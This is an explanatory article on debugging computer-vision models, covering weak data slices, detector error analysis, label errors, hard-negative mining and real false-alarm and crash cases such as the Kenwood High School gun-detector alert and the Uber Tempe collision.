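# Debugging computer-vision models: finding mispredictions, false positives and weak data slices for safety

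## What is a weak slice, and how can a good average hide one?

A computer-vision model takes an image and returns an answer about it, such as that a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung or that a pedestrian stands at the left edge of a camera frame. Developers usually judge such a model by its average score on thousands of test images. To debug it, engineers collect the mispredictions behind that score, which are outputs that disagree with the correct answer. They then look for what the affected images share and change the data or the model to remove the errors. In a car or a hospital, the pattern of the errors can matter more than their number. For example, missing one pedestrian in thirty at random poses a different danger from missing most pedestrians on rainy nights.

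### Tasks and scores

Most vision models do one of three tasks. A classifier labels a whole image, an object detector draws a box around each object and names it, and a segmentation model labels every pixel. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) treats all three as classification at the image, object or pixel level, so the same few error terms apply to each.

The ground truth is the label that counts as correct, but it can be wrong. Annotators make mistakes, and for one widely used collection of chest X-rays, software extracted the labels from doctors' written reports.

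A model normally gives each answer a confidence score and reports only the answers that score above a threshold set by the developer. A false positive is a report of something that is not there, and a false negative is a real object that the model misses. Precision is the share of reports that are right, TP/(TP + FP). Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real objects that the model finds, TP/(TP + FN). Here TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Lowering the threshold typically raises recall and lowers precision, as *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) explains. Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians. At a high threshold, a detector might find 70 of them and raise 5 false alarms, for a precision of 93% and a recall of 70%. At a low threshold, it might find 90 and raise 60 false alarms, for a precision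 of 60% and a recall of 90%.

Detection needs one more rule, because a predicted box rarely matches the true box exactly. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to the side has an IoU of 0.5. Testers choose a minimum IoU, often 0.5. Under the usual convention, given in *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021), a box above the minimum is a true positive, a box below it is a false positive, and a real object the detector misses is a false negative.

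Average precision summarises precision over the whole range of confidence thresholds for one class of object, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of those values over all classes. mAP@0.50 uses a minimum IoU of 0.50, while mAP@0.50:0.95 is the stricter mean over minimum IoUs from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 (*Cognitive-YOLO*, 2025). Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, found that a well-known cell-segmentation competition introduced a different formula under the name "mean average precision" in 2018, and that influential later papers copied it.

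Medical papers often also report the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Slices and the arithmetic of averages

A slice is a group of images, or of objects in images, that share a property a person could describe: vintage cars, pedestrians at night, X-rays from one type of scanner. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give a formal condition for a weak one. With accuracy as the score, a model is weak on a slice *S* when

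$$\text{accuracy on } S \;<\; \text{accuracy on all other images} \;-\; \varepsilon$$

The margin ε depends on the application. Eyuboglu and colleagues used 10 percentage points in their experiments, so a slice nine points below the rest would not count as weak. That gap may be harmless in software that sorts holiday photographs but unacceptable in software that triggers the brakes.

Take a test set of 10,000 street images, most of them from daytime and a few from rainy nights.

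| Images | Number | Accuracy | Errors | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 9,700 | 97% | 291 | 71% |
| Rainy night | 300 | 60% | 120 | 29% |
| All | 10,000 | 95.9% | 411 | 100% |

Rainy nights make up 3% of the images and produce 29% of the errors, yet they pull the average down by only 1.1 points. The general rule is that the average equals the accuracy elsewhere minus the slice's share times the gap, here 97 − 0.03 × 37. A small share makes almost any gap disappear. If the model got every single rainy-night image wrong, the average would still be 94.1%. (Some authors measure the gap from the overall average instead of from the other images. For a slice this small the choice hardly matters: 35.9 points against 37.)

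A good average can also hide failures within a single image. Reinke and colleagues show a segmentation example in which the model misses whole lesions but has nearly perfect pixel-level sensitivity, because the large lesions contain most of the lesion pixels.

The 120 rainy-night errors are systematic. The hour and the weather can be used to predict when the model is likely to fail, and it will keep failing on rainy nights. The 291 daytime errors may have nothing describable in common. To tell the two kinds apart, the tester has to define the group by something visible in the images, independently of the model's output. "All the images that the model got wrong" has an accuracy of zero but is useless as a slice. Small groups can also look weak by chance. If errors fall at random on 3% of images, about one in eight groups of 20 images will contain at least two errors, giving an accuracy of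 90% or less. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) warn in *CB-SLICE* that automatic searches return such noisy groups alongside the systematic ones. They rank a group higher when its members share the same wrong answer and resemble one another.

### The chest-drain case

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied an existing classifier for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist visually reviewed its false positives and false negatives and noticed that collapsed lungs without a drain appeared repeatedly among the false negatives. The team then labelled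 each pneumothorax image in the test set "drain" or "no drain" and scored the classifier on each group separately.

The overall AUROC was 0.87, in line with the published result for that type of model. It was 0.94 for images with a drain and 0.77 for those without, and precision fell from 0.90 to 0.60. The overall score looked good partly because 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set contained a drain.

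A drain means that someone has already diagnosed the collapsed lung and begun treating it. Treated cases are usually benign, while an untreated collapsed lung can kill, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed an alarm. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this example "quite extreme", but they expect milder versions elsewhere, since serious forms of a disease tend to be rarer than mild ones and therefore count for less in an average. They call the general problem hidden stratification, meaning that a class such as "pneumothorax" contains unlabelled subgroups on which the model's performance differs.

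That classifier is old, but newer models show the same problem. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six newer models that learned from X-rays paired with text. Five of them scored better when the pneumothorax images contained drains; the sixth, CXR-CLIP, was close to chance on pneumothorax anyway. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, looked at the smallest collapsed lungs, which are the hardest to see. The best model found 96.7% of them when a tube was present. Without a tube, every model they tested did no better than random guessing until they retrained it for the task, and even then one of the stronger models reached only 72%. In their data, a tube appeared in 77% of the images with a small pneumothorax and in 11% of those with none, so a rule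 that looked only for the tube would have done quite well.

By contrast, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained a simple classifier on top of MedCLIP, one of the models in Sourget and colleagues' test, and found an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. It is too early to conclude that this solves the problem, because the drain labels for images without pneumothorax came from another model. When the team inspected five images by eye, three labelled "no drain" plainly contained one. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that the labels used to define a slice need checking too.

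### Three usual causes

Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed published weak slices and sorted them by cause.

A model may never learn slices that are rare in the training data, because they contribute little to the total error that training reduces. Konforti and colleagues cite skin-lesion classifiers that do noticeably worse on dark skin, which the training data underrepresent. Faint visual signs also make a slice harder. A hip-fracture model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined had a sensitivity of 98.1% overall, but 91.1% on fractures of one uncommon type and 90.0% on subtle fractures.

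The chest drain is an example of the second kind, spurious correlation, in which a feature correlates with the right answer in the training data without causing it. The weak slice is then the set of images where the feature and the truth disagree. The model tends to miss collapsed lungs without drains, producing false negatives, and to flag lungs that have drains but no collapse, producing false positives. Melanoma detectors have shown the same fault with the ink that dermatologists use to mark suspicious moles.

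Bad labels are the third cause. Annotators from one country may misread another country's street signs, and a model trained on their labels learns the mistakes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a likely case in a collection of bone and joint X-rays labeled "normal" or "abnormal". Degenerative joint disease was common, at 43% of the abnormal cases, but only 60% of the cases with the disease were labeled "abnormal", and the model's AUROC was 0.76 on that group, against 0.91 overall. Images with metal hardware were much rarer, at 11%, yet the model's AUROC on them was 0.98, so the number of examples in a group is a poor guide to where a model is weak.

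### Embeddings

*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises scoring each important group separately. Doing so requires a record of which group each image belongs to. Hospitals routinely record age and sex, but the chest X-ray collection had no column for drains. More generally, *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the failures that matter clinically do not always correspond to the information developers have.

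Embeddings can help find weak slices when the dataset has no column for a condition such as weather. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image, and similar images get similar lists. It works like a position on a floor where someone has laid out thousands of street photographs with similar ones side by side. Dry daytime roads collect in one area, night scenes in another, and wet night scenes form a patch of their own. A position on the floor takes two numbers, while the models that Li and colleagues compared use between 512 and 1,536. If the photographs that the vision model mispredicted cluster in one patch, that patch may be a weak slice, even if nobody recorded the weather.

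A joint image-text embedding represents images and sentences as points in the same space. Its developers train one network on images and another on text, using captioned pictures, so that each picture ends up close to its own description. CLIP is the best-known example. The sentence "a wet street at night" should then lie closer to a group of wet-night images than a sentence about sunshine does. Domino uses this idea to name slices, since the sentence nearest to a group of images suggests a name for it.

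In four of the six models that Sourget and colleagues examined, images and texts occupied clearly separate regions of the embedding. Users can still find the text nearest to an image, but the distance between them means little. An embedding can also leave out whatever causes the errors. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training teaches networks to ignore nuisance variation, so failures that come from how a scanner forms its images may not appear as a cluster in the embedding at all.

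### The debugging cycle

Engineers usually find a weak slice, describe it, confirm it, repair it and then retest the model. In the street example, an engineer first finds a cluster of errors and then describes it, perhaps as "wet roads at night". The description is still a guess, since the errors might come from headlight glare rather than rain. To confirm it, the engineer gathers new images that fit the description, including ones that the model gets right, and measures accuracy on them.

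Whether a confirmed weak slice is worth fixing depends on how the model will be used. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* describes an image classifier that seemed to struggle with racing cars and with cars photographed from the inside. A sports broadcaster would care a lot about the errors on racing cars, while a maker of self-driving cars might not mind the errors on interiors. The fix may be new training images, corrected labels or a training method that gives the weak group more weight.

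Retesting has to cover the whole test set as well as the slice. Suppose a repair raises accuracy on rainy-night images from 60% to 80% but lowers it on daytime images by one percentage point. Rainy-night errors fall from 120 to 60, daytime errors rise from 291 to 388, and average accuracy drops from 95.9% to 95.5%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error causes on the road. The retest results can later serve as evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

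## How are single mispredictions found and sorted by cause?

The debugging cycle starts with a list of mispredictions, and the simplest way to use the list is to read through it. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues tried this in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*. They had a standard classifier pick out cars among the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and it made 155 errors. Several of these were photographs of cars that the ground truth listed as something else. The team found it slow and difficult to spot trends by eye, and a larger test set may produce thousands of errors. Most engineers therefore sort the errors before looking at them closely.

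### The confusion matrix and the loss ranking

A confusion matrix counts a classifier's answers by label and by prediction. Here is an invented one for 1,300 images of vehicles.

| Label | Predicted car | Predicted truck | Predicted bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 940 | 50 | 10 |
| Truck | 20 | 175 | 5 |
| Bus | 4 | 16 | 80 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal. The model's most common error was mistaking cars for trucks, which it did 50 times, but this affected only 5% of the cars. It mistook 16 buses for trucks, which is 16% of the buses. To see which class is weakest, an engineer has to divide each count by its row total.

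The matrix treats all the images in a cell alike. The 16 buses might be school buses, buses at night, or trucks with the wrong label. In the chest-drain case, the collapsed lungs that the classifier missed would all be in one cell, whether or not the patient had a drain. The matrix also leaves out confidence, so a wrong answer at 51% confidence counts as much as one at 99%.

Ranking images by loss takes the model's confidence into account. The loss is the number that training reduces. For most classifiers, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the labelled class, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01 give losses of 0.11, 0.69 and 4.6 respectively. Images whose labelled class received the lowest probability rank highest.

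When a model's prediction disagrees with the label, the label is often wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) ranked the ImageNet validation images by the average probability that 66 classifiers gave to the label, then compared the labels with a newer human relabelling. In the lowest-ranked 4% or so, 58% of the labels were wrong, compared with 11.1% in the whole set. All 66 classifiers got 1,892 images wrong. Leaving out the few on which the annotators were unsure, 61% of these had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were truly hard images, meaning correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no classifier named anything that was there.

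ImageNet is unusually messy. Guo counts only 0.8% of labels as wrong in the test set of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images. Still, the top of a loss ranking is more useful for finding bad labels than weak slices. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on most rainy-night images, each has a loss of 0.92 and ranks well below the odd images and the bad labels. Methods that cluster similar errors try to find such groups.

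### Sorting a detector's errors

An object detector can fail in more ways than a classifier because it also must put each box in the right place. Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai published the first influential scheme for sorting these failures in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (2012). They took a detector's most confident false positives and separated location errors from confusions with similar classes, other classes or the background. Bolya, Foley and colleagues point out in *TIDE* (2020) that this scheme required a separate analysis of false negatives and a hand-made list of similar classes. It also counted a box with both the wrong class and the wrong position as "wrong class".

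TIDE, a toolbox by Bolya and colleagues, sorts every false positive and false negative into six types. It compares each wrong box with the real objects in the image by IoU, using cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.1.

| Error type | Rule | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | Change the class |
| Poor location | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of the right class | Move the box onto the object |
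| Both | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of another class | Delete the box |
| Duplicate | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object that a more confident box has already matched | Delete the box |
| Background | IoU of at most 0.1 with every object | Delete the box |
| Missed | A real object that the detector did not find, unless a wrong-class or poor-location error explains the miss | Remove the object from the count |

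TIDE corrects all the errors of one type, recalculates the average precision (AP) and records the gain. It then restores the original output and moves on to the next type. Simply counting the errors of each type would be misleading, because a false alarm with low confidence barely affects AP.

Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians, A to D, and the detector reports four boxes. From most to least confident, they are a correct box on A, a false alarm on an empty wall, a box that overlaps B with an IoU of only 0.4, and a correct box on C. The detector never reports D. In a simplified form, AP is the mean of four values, one for each pedestrian. Each value is the precision at the point in the list where the detector finds that pedestrian, or zero if it does not find them. The precision is 1/1 at A and 2/4 at C, so the AP is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4, or 37.5%.

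| Type corrected | AP afterwards | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Background: delete the box on the wall | 41.7% | 4.2 |
| Missed: remove D from the count | 50.0% | 12.5 |
| Poor location: move the third box onto B | 62.5% | 25.0 |

(In the last row, B counts as 0.75 rather than 0.67, because AP uses the best precision at that point or later in the list.) An engineer trying to raise the score would work on box placement first.

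The separate gains add up to 41.7 points, but correcting all three errors together would add 62.5 and bring the AP to 100%. Some older tools avoided this mismatch by leaving each correction in place while they made the next, but then the gain from each correction depends on the order. Deleting the box on the wall last lifts the AP from 83.3% to 100%, a gain of 16.7 points instead of 4.2. Bolya and colleagues found the same distortion with a real detector, where background errors looked far more important when the tool corrected them late.

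They also applied TIDE to Mask R-CNN, a popular detector at the time, on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with boxes around the objects. At a minimum IoU of 0.5, the AP was 61.7%. Missed objects lowered AP by 7.0 points, poor location by 6.2, background by 4.1 and wrong class by 3.3, while the other two types had little effect. Raising the minimum IoU to 0.8 increased the loss from poor location to 31.6 points, but the loss from missed objects stayed at about 7. An engineer therefore has to decide how tight the boxes need to be before reading the breakdown. A robot that grips objects needs tight boxes, but looser ones can be enough for marking tumours because a doctor can correct the outline by hand.

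The breakdown can also show a trade-off that the average hides. One modification to Mask R-CNN raised its segmentation AP by only 0.2 points, from 58.1% to 58.3%. It reduced the AP lost to poor localization by 1.5 points but made wrong-class and background errors worse.

TIDE classifies errors by how they appear in the output, which may not show which part of the detector caused them. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) reports that most of the errors TIDE labels as location errors come from the part of the detector that assigns classes. A detector usually considers many candidate boxes for one object, so a well-placed box could receive a low class score and lose to a badly placed one. In that case, retraining the part that positions the boxes would help little. The gain in AP is also a poor measure of danger, because missing a pedestrian and detecting one who isn't there can lower AP by the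 same amount.

It is hard to tell how widely engineers use TIDE today. *Underwater Object Detection in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends it alongside the tool Diagnosis, which compares a detector's performance on objects of different sizes and shapes. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort errors more coarsely, into missed objects, false reports and badly placed outlines. They keep the image region of each error so they can later look for a shared cause, such as a particular kind of obstruction. Several earlier methods scored whole images instead, which makes it hard to tell which object in a crowded street the detector got wrong.

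### When the label is wrong

Bolya and colleagues inspected the 100 most confident location errors and the 100 most confident background errors that Mask R-CNN made on COCO. They traced 30 of the location errors and 50 of the background errors to bad annotations. Annotators had drawn some boxes too large and left some objects out. An engineer who assumed that all the background errors were the detector's mistakes might train it to ignore real objects.

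Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe an algorithm that looks for wrong labels by comparing them with a model's probabilities:

1. Split the data into, say, four parts. Train a model on three of them and record its probabilities for the fourth. Repeat this until every image has probabilities from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each class, take all the images that carry its label and average the probability that the model gives to that class. This mean is the threshold for the class.
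3. For each image, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, keep the one with the highest probability.
4. Flag the image if that class differs from its label.

A model might give an image labelled "dog" a probability of 0.85 for "cat" and 0.10 for "dog". If the threshold is 0.80 for cats and 0.70 for dogs, the image passes only the cat threshold, so the algorithm flags it as a probable cat. The model gives "cat" a higher probability for this image than it does on average for images labelled "cat".

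A confusion matrix would also have caught this image, because "cat" was the model's top answer. The thresholds matter when a model is more confident about some classes than others. If the cat threshold were 0.90, the algorithm would not flag an image with a cat probability of 0.85. Suppose another image labelled "dog" gets 0.50 for "dog" and 0.45 for "fox", and the fox threshold is only 0.40 because the model is generally unsure about foxes. The top answer matches the label, so the confusion matrix shows no error, but the algorithm flags the image as a probable fox.

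The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. A leopard image is more likely to be mislabeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but the method treats every leopard image as equally likely to be mislabeled. Annotators presumably make more mistakes on dark or blurred images, so the assumption is doubtful for the night and bad-weather slices that matter for driving.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, ran confident learning on ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. For most of the sets, five crowd workers judged each flagged item, and the team counted an error when fewer than three workers agreed with the given label. The team estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. In the ImageNet validation set, confident learning flagged 5,440 images, and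 the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the set. In CIFAR-10, they confirmed only 54 of 275 flagged images. The average confirmation rate was 51%, so people need to review flagged items before changing labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors confident learning flags and those people recognise.

The 5.8% was a minimum because nobody checked the images that the algorithm had not flagged. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators relabelled the ImageNet validation set from scratch, with suggestions from several models, and judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% contained nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The error rate depends on the rules the annotators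 followed. Guo compared the new labels with an older relabelling that puts the error rate at 15.7%, and the two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images.

### Checks that need no labels

A fleet of cars records far more video than anyone can label. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) proposed looking for errors with short pieces of code that test whether a model's outputs make sense together. If a detector reports a car in one video frame, not in the next, and again in the third in nearly the same place, it probably missed the car in the middle frame. The code catches this by linking overlapping boxes from frame to frame and flagging any object that disappears and returns within a set time.

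The team tried four such checks on vehicles. For each, they drew 50 flagged cases at random and counted how many contained a real error by the model.

| Check | What it flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | An object disappears and soon returns | 96% |
| Appear | An object shows up only briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agree | The laser scanner reports an object where the camera model does not | 98% |

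With only fifty cases, a check whose true precision is 94% would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. But the checks did find errors that a search for low confidence would miss, including some boxes with higher confidence than 94% of the boxes in the video.

Checks with high precision can still miss most errors. For example, a check for flickering does not catch a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame. The team also had to think of each check in advance, and an engineer cannot tell from a long list of flags where to start.

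*Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) addresses the last two problems with a system called Fixy. Fixy uses existing labels to learn what is normal, such as the usual volume of a truck or the usual speed of a car. It follows each object through time and scores how typical its measurements are. If a detector reports an object that behaves like a typical truck and no annotator has labelled it, the annotators probably missed a truck. To find detector errors, Fixy reverses the ranking and puts the least typical objects first. It can check an object that has no label, but it needs older labels to learn from.

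On a public driving dataset from Lyft, 69% of Fixy's top ten suggestions per scene were objects that the annotators had missed. The hand-written check reached 39% when the team sorted its flags by the detector's confidence and 32% when the flags were in random order. On the team's own driving data, Fixy's lead over the sorted flags was much smaller, at 76% against 71%. The team also searched one 15-second scene exhaustively and found 24 missing objects, of which Fixy had found 18. In the same data, Fixy found a motorcycle, visible for less than a second, that an internal audit had missed.

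The team then used Fixy to look for detector errors that the hand-written checks could not find. In five scenes, 82% of Fixy's top ten suggestions were real errors, compared with 42% for a method that picks out predictions near the confidence threshold. The detector was up to 95% confident in some of the errors Fixy found.

### Confident errors and ambiguous images

All these methods detect errors only through a disagreement with the label, a low probability or an implausible movement. For example, a detector might mistake a life-sized poster of a person at a bus stop for a real person and draw a steady, well-shaped box around it in every frame, with high confidence. None of the consistency checks would flag this false positive, and only a correct label would reveal it. If the annotator had also labelled the poster as a person, the error would not appear on the list of mispredictions.

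Models repeat the mistakes in their labels. By Guo's figures, only about a fifth of ImageNet's wrong labels are on images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. On the rest, at least one classifier gave the wrong label as its answer and was scored as correct. The 2021 audit found that larger models were more prone to this. On the mislabelled images, they scored higher than smaller models against the original labels but lower against the corrected ones.

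Some images have no single correct label. Bolya and colleagues ask whether an annotator should label a mannequin as a person, or the reflection of an object as the object. Volkov and colleagues found so many such cases that they added tags for reflections and for toys and drawings. They also first asked annotators to label every visible object, but the labels then depended on how hard each annotator looked, so they switched to objects that stand out at first sight. More careful labelling reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. On a set of difficult images where the language model GPT-4o's answer differed from the trained annotators' answer, the annotators accepted the model's answer, or added it to their own, about half the time.

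A developer can accept several answers for an ambiguous image, as Volkov and colleagues do, or leave the image out of the score. In a car, the right choice depends on what the software does next. A pedestrian's reflection in a shop window should not trigger the brakes, but it may be the first sign of someone about to come round the corner.

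## Why do false positives need their own analysis?

An engineer can count a detector's misses by going through the list of labelled objects and checking whether the detector found each one. No such list exists for false positives. A gun detector can report a gun anywhere in a picture, mistaking a shadow, a folded umbrella or a hand holding a phone for one. Test sets usually contain few of these harmless lookalikes, because developers build the sets by looking for pictures of guns.

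Many test sets are also too small to show how often a detector will raise false alarms in use. Suppose a gun detector checks 1,000,000 scenes a day from a school system's cameras. If it raises a false alarm on 1 scene in 10,000, staff will get about 100 false alarms a day. Yet the same detector has a 37% chance of making no errors on a test set of 10,000 gun-free scenes. Real footage makes the problem worse, because 10,000 frames of one corridor vary far less than frames from 10,000 different places.

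### Hard-negative mining

Engineers have collected false positives by hard-negative mining since the face detectors of the 1990s. A negative is an image, or part of one, that doesn't contain the target object. A hard negative is one in which the model reports the target anyway. For a gun detector, the procedure might go like this:

1. Train a first version on labelled guns and random pieces of background.
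2. Gather footage that almost certainly contains no guns, such as several weeks of ordinary school video.
3. Run the detector on the footage with a low threshold. Nearly every report will be a false positive, so nobody has to draw boxes first.
4. Sort the reports by confidence and merge the near-duplicates. One umbrella on a hook could produce hundreds of reports in an hour.
5. Have a person check the top of the list for real guns, such as a police officer's holstered pistol.
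6. Label the remaining reports as background, add them to the training data and retrain.
7. Run the new version on fresh footage and repeat until a round turns up few new errors.

Using the detector to search for hard negatives saves a lot of work. If the detector is wrong on 1 scene in 100,000, an engineer who picks 10,000 scenes at random will probably find no hard negatives, while running the detector on 1,000,000 scenes should find about ten.

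The manual check matters because unlabelled real objects tend to end up near the top of the list, as they did on COCO, and using them as background examples would train the detector to ignore guns. Even correct examples can reduce recall. After training on hundreds of hands holding phones labelled as background, a detector may stop reporting small pistols held the same way, so the engineer has to measure recall again after each round.

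Mining also finds only what the footage contains. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* mentions a detector from the company ZeroEyes that mistook a pupil's clarinet for a weapon and sent a school into lockdown. The pupil was wearing camouflage for a dress-up day and held the clarinet like a rifle, according to *When AI Sees Guns Everywhere*, a self-published article by rawveg. Years of video from the same school might not contain a similar scene.

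### Why most alerts about rare events are false

In a hypothetical example, a gun detector checks 1,000,000 scenes a day and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 of them. It finds 90% of real guns, and a real gun appears in one scene every 1,000 days. Over 1,000 days, it raises 10,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 correct ones, so about one alert in 11,000 is real.

In general, if a share π of scenes contain a gun, the detector has recall *r*, and it raises a false alarm on a share *f* of the gun-free scenes, then

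$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here π is one in a billion, *r* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.00001, which gives a precision of 0.009%. The detector handles 99.999% of scenes correctly, but guns are so rare that false alerts still far outnumber real ones. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1.1 billion scenes.

Precision therefore depends heavily on the share of test scenes that contain guns. On a test set of 1,000 scenes with guns and 1,000 without, the same detector would find about 900 guns and almost certainly raise no false alarms, for a precision of 100%. Its recall would be 90% in both the test set and the school, if the guns were equally easy to see.

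Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more guns. The table adds two invented settings to the one above.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Guns found | False alarms per day | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 100 | 1 in 103,000 |
| Middle | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10 | 1 in 11,000 |
| High | 1 in 1,000,000 | 70% | 1 | 1 in 1,400 |

Raising the threshold from middle to high spares the staff nine false alarms a day but triples the share of guns missed, from 10% to 30%. Even at the high threshold, an alert is almost certainly false, so somebody has to check it before the police come.

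### The bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's public schools, in the US state of Maryland, run a gun detector called Omnilert on about 9,500 cameras. On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice, holding a bag of crisps. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, published the school officials' timeline of that evening:

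- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert sent an alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: Safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- 7:17 p.m.: The principal reported the alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct.
- 7:23 p.m.: Police arrived.

Officers drew their guns, then handcuffed and searched the students. They found no weapon.

People had checked the image twice before the principal acted. A company spokesperson told CBS News that the image closely resembled a gun and that Omnilert had "verified and forwarded" it within seconds (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*). The school system's reviewers then recognised the mistake and cancelled the alert, which should have ended the matter.

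Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated why it did not. The Banner reports that the office found the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image, and that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. The principal told investigators they noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police, who had already cleared the school grounds. The office could not confirm that administrators had received the training the school system described, because nobody produced attendance records. Fifteen people had received the alert. The office recommended reconsidering that number, using the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and training senior staff and police twice a year. It also found that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News'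 *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

The inspector general's office attributed the original false positive to the position and angle of Allen's hand and said the crisp bag was not the cause, while the company's spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. An engineer would need to know which explanation is right, because the first would mean adding training images of empty or harmless hands at hip level and the second would mean adding images of shiny packaging. Staging the same pose with and without the bag would help show which is right.

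The office also found no racial bias. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that bias played a part. According to The Banner, the office reached this finding because the software doesn't consider race or gender and analyzes only a moving object. That is weak evidence, because a model can perform worse on one group without receiving a label for it, as some skin-lesion classifiers do on dark skin. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would be a better test.

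The four students sued on 17 November 2026, alleging negligence, false arrest and violations of their constitutional rights. *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) lists Omnilert, the school system and the county among the defendants. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, the students say in their complaint that the alert had a 90% confidence rating and that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot more than ten minutes after the cancellation. Their lawyer told WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*) that the principal had overridden the cancellation, but according to the inspector general, she hadn't seen it. No court has ruled on any of this.

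The lawyer also claimed that the county gets 12 false positives a day, close to the ten in the invented example. According to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, the lawsuit cites the inspector general's report to say that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. The Banner reports the narrower finding that, of thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% required staff to call the police. These measures differ slightly, because an alert about a police officer's own gun would be correct but need no response. Still, the true share of false positives is probably very high.

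### The one-second delay in Tempe

A false alarm can make a self-driving car brake hard for no reason, which is dangerous because the driver behind may not stop in time. Such braking has led manufacturers to recall cars. Developers may therefore be tempted to make a system wait before it acts on a detection. Uber's test cars had a delay of this kind in March 2018, when one of them killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

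The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the following sequence.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
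|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The system detected her in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her class, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was steadily crossing the road. A consistency check like those Kang and colleagues wrote could have caught this fault in testing by flagging any tracked object that changes class several times within a few seconds.

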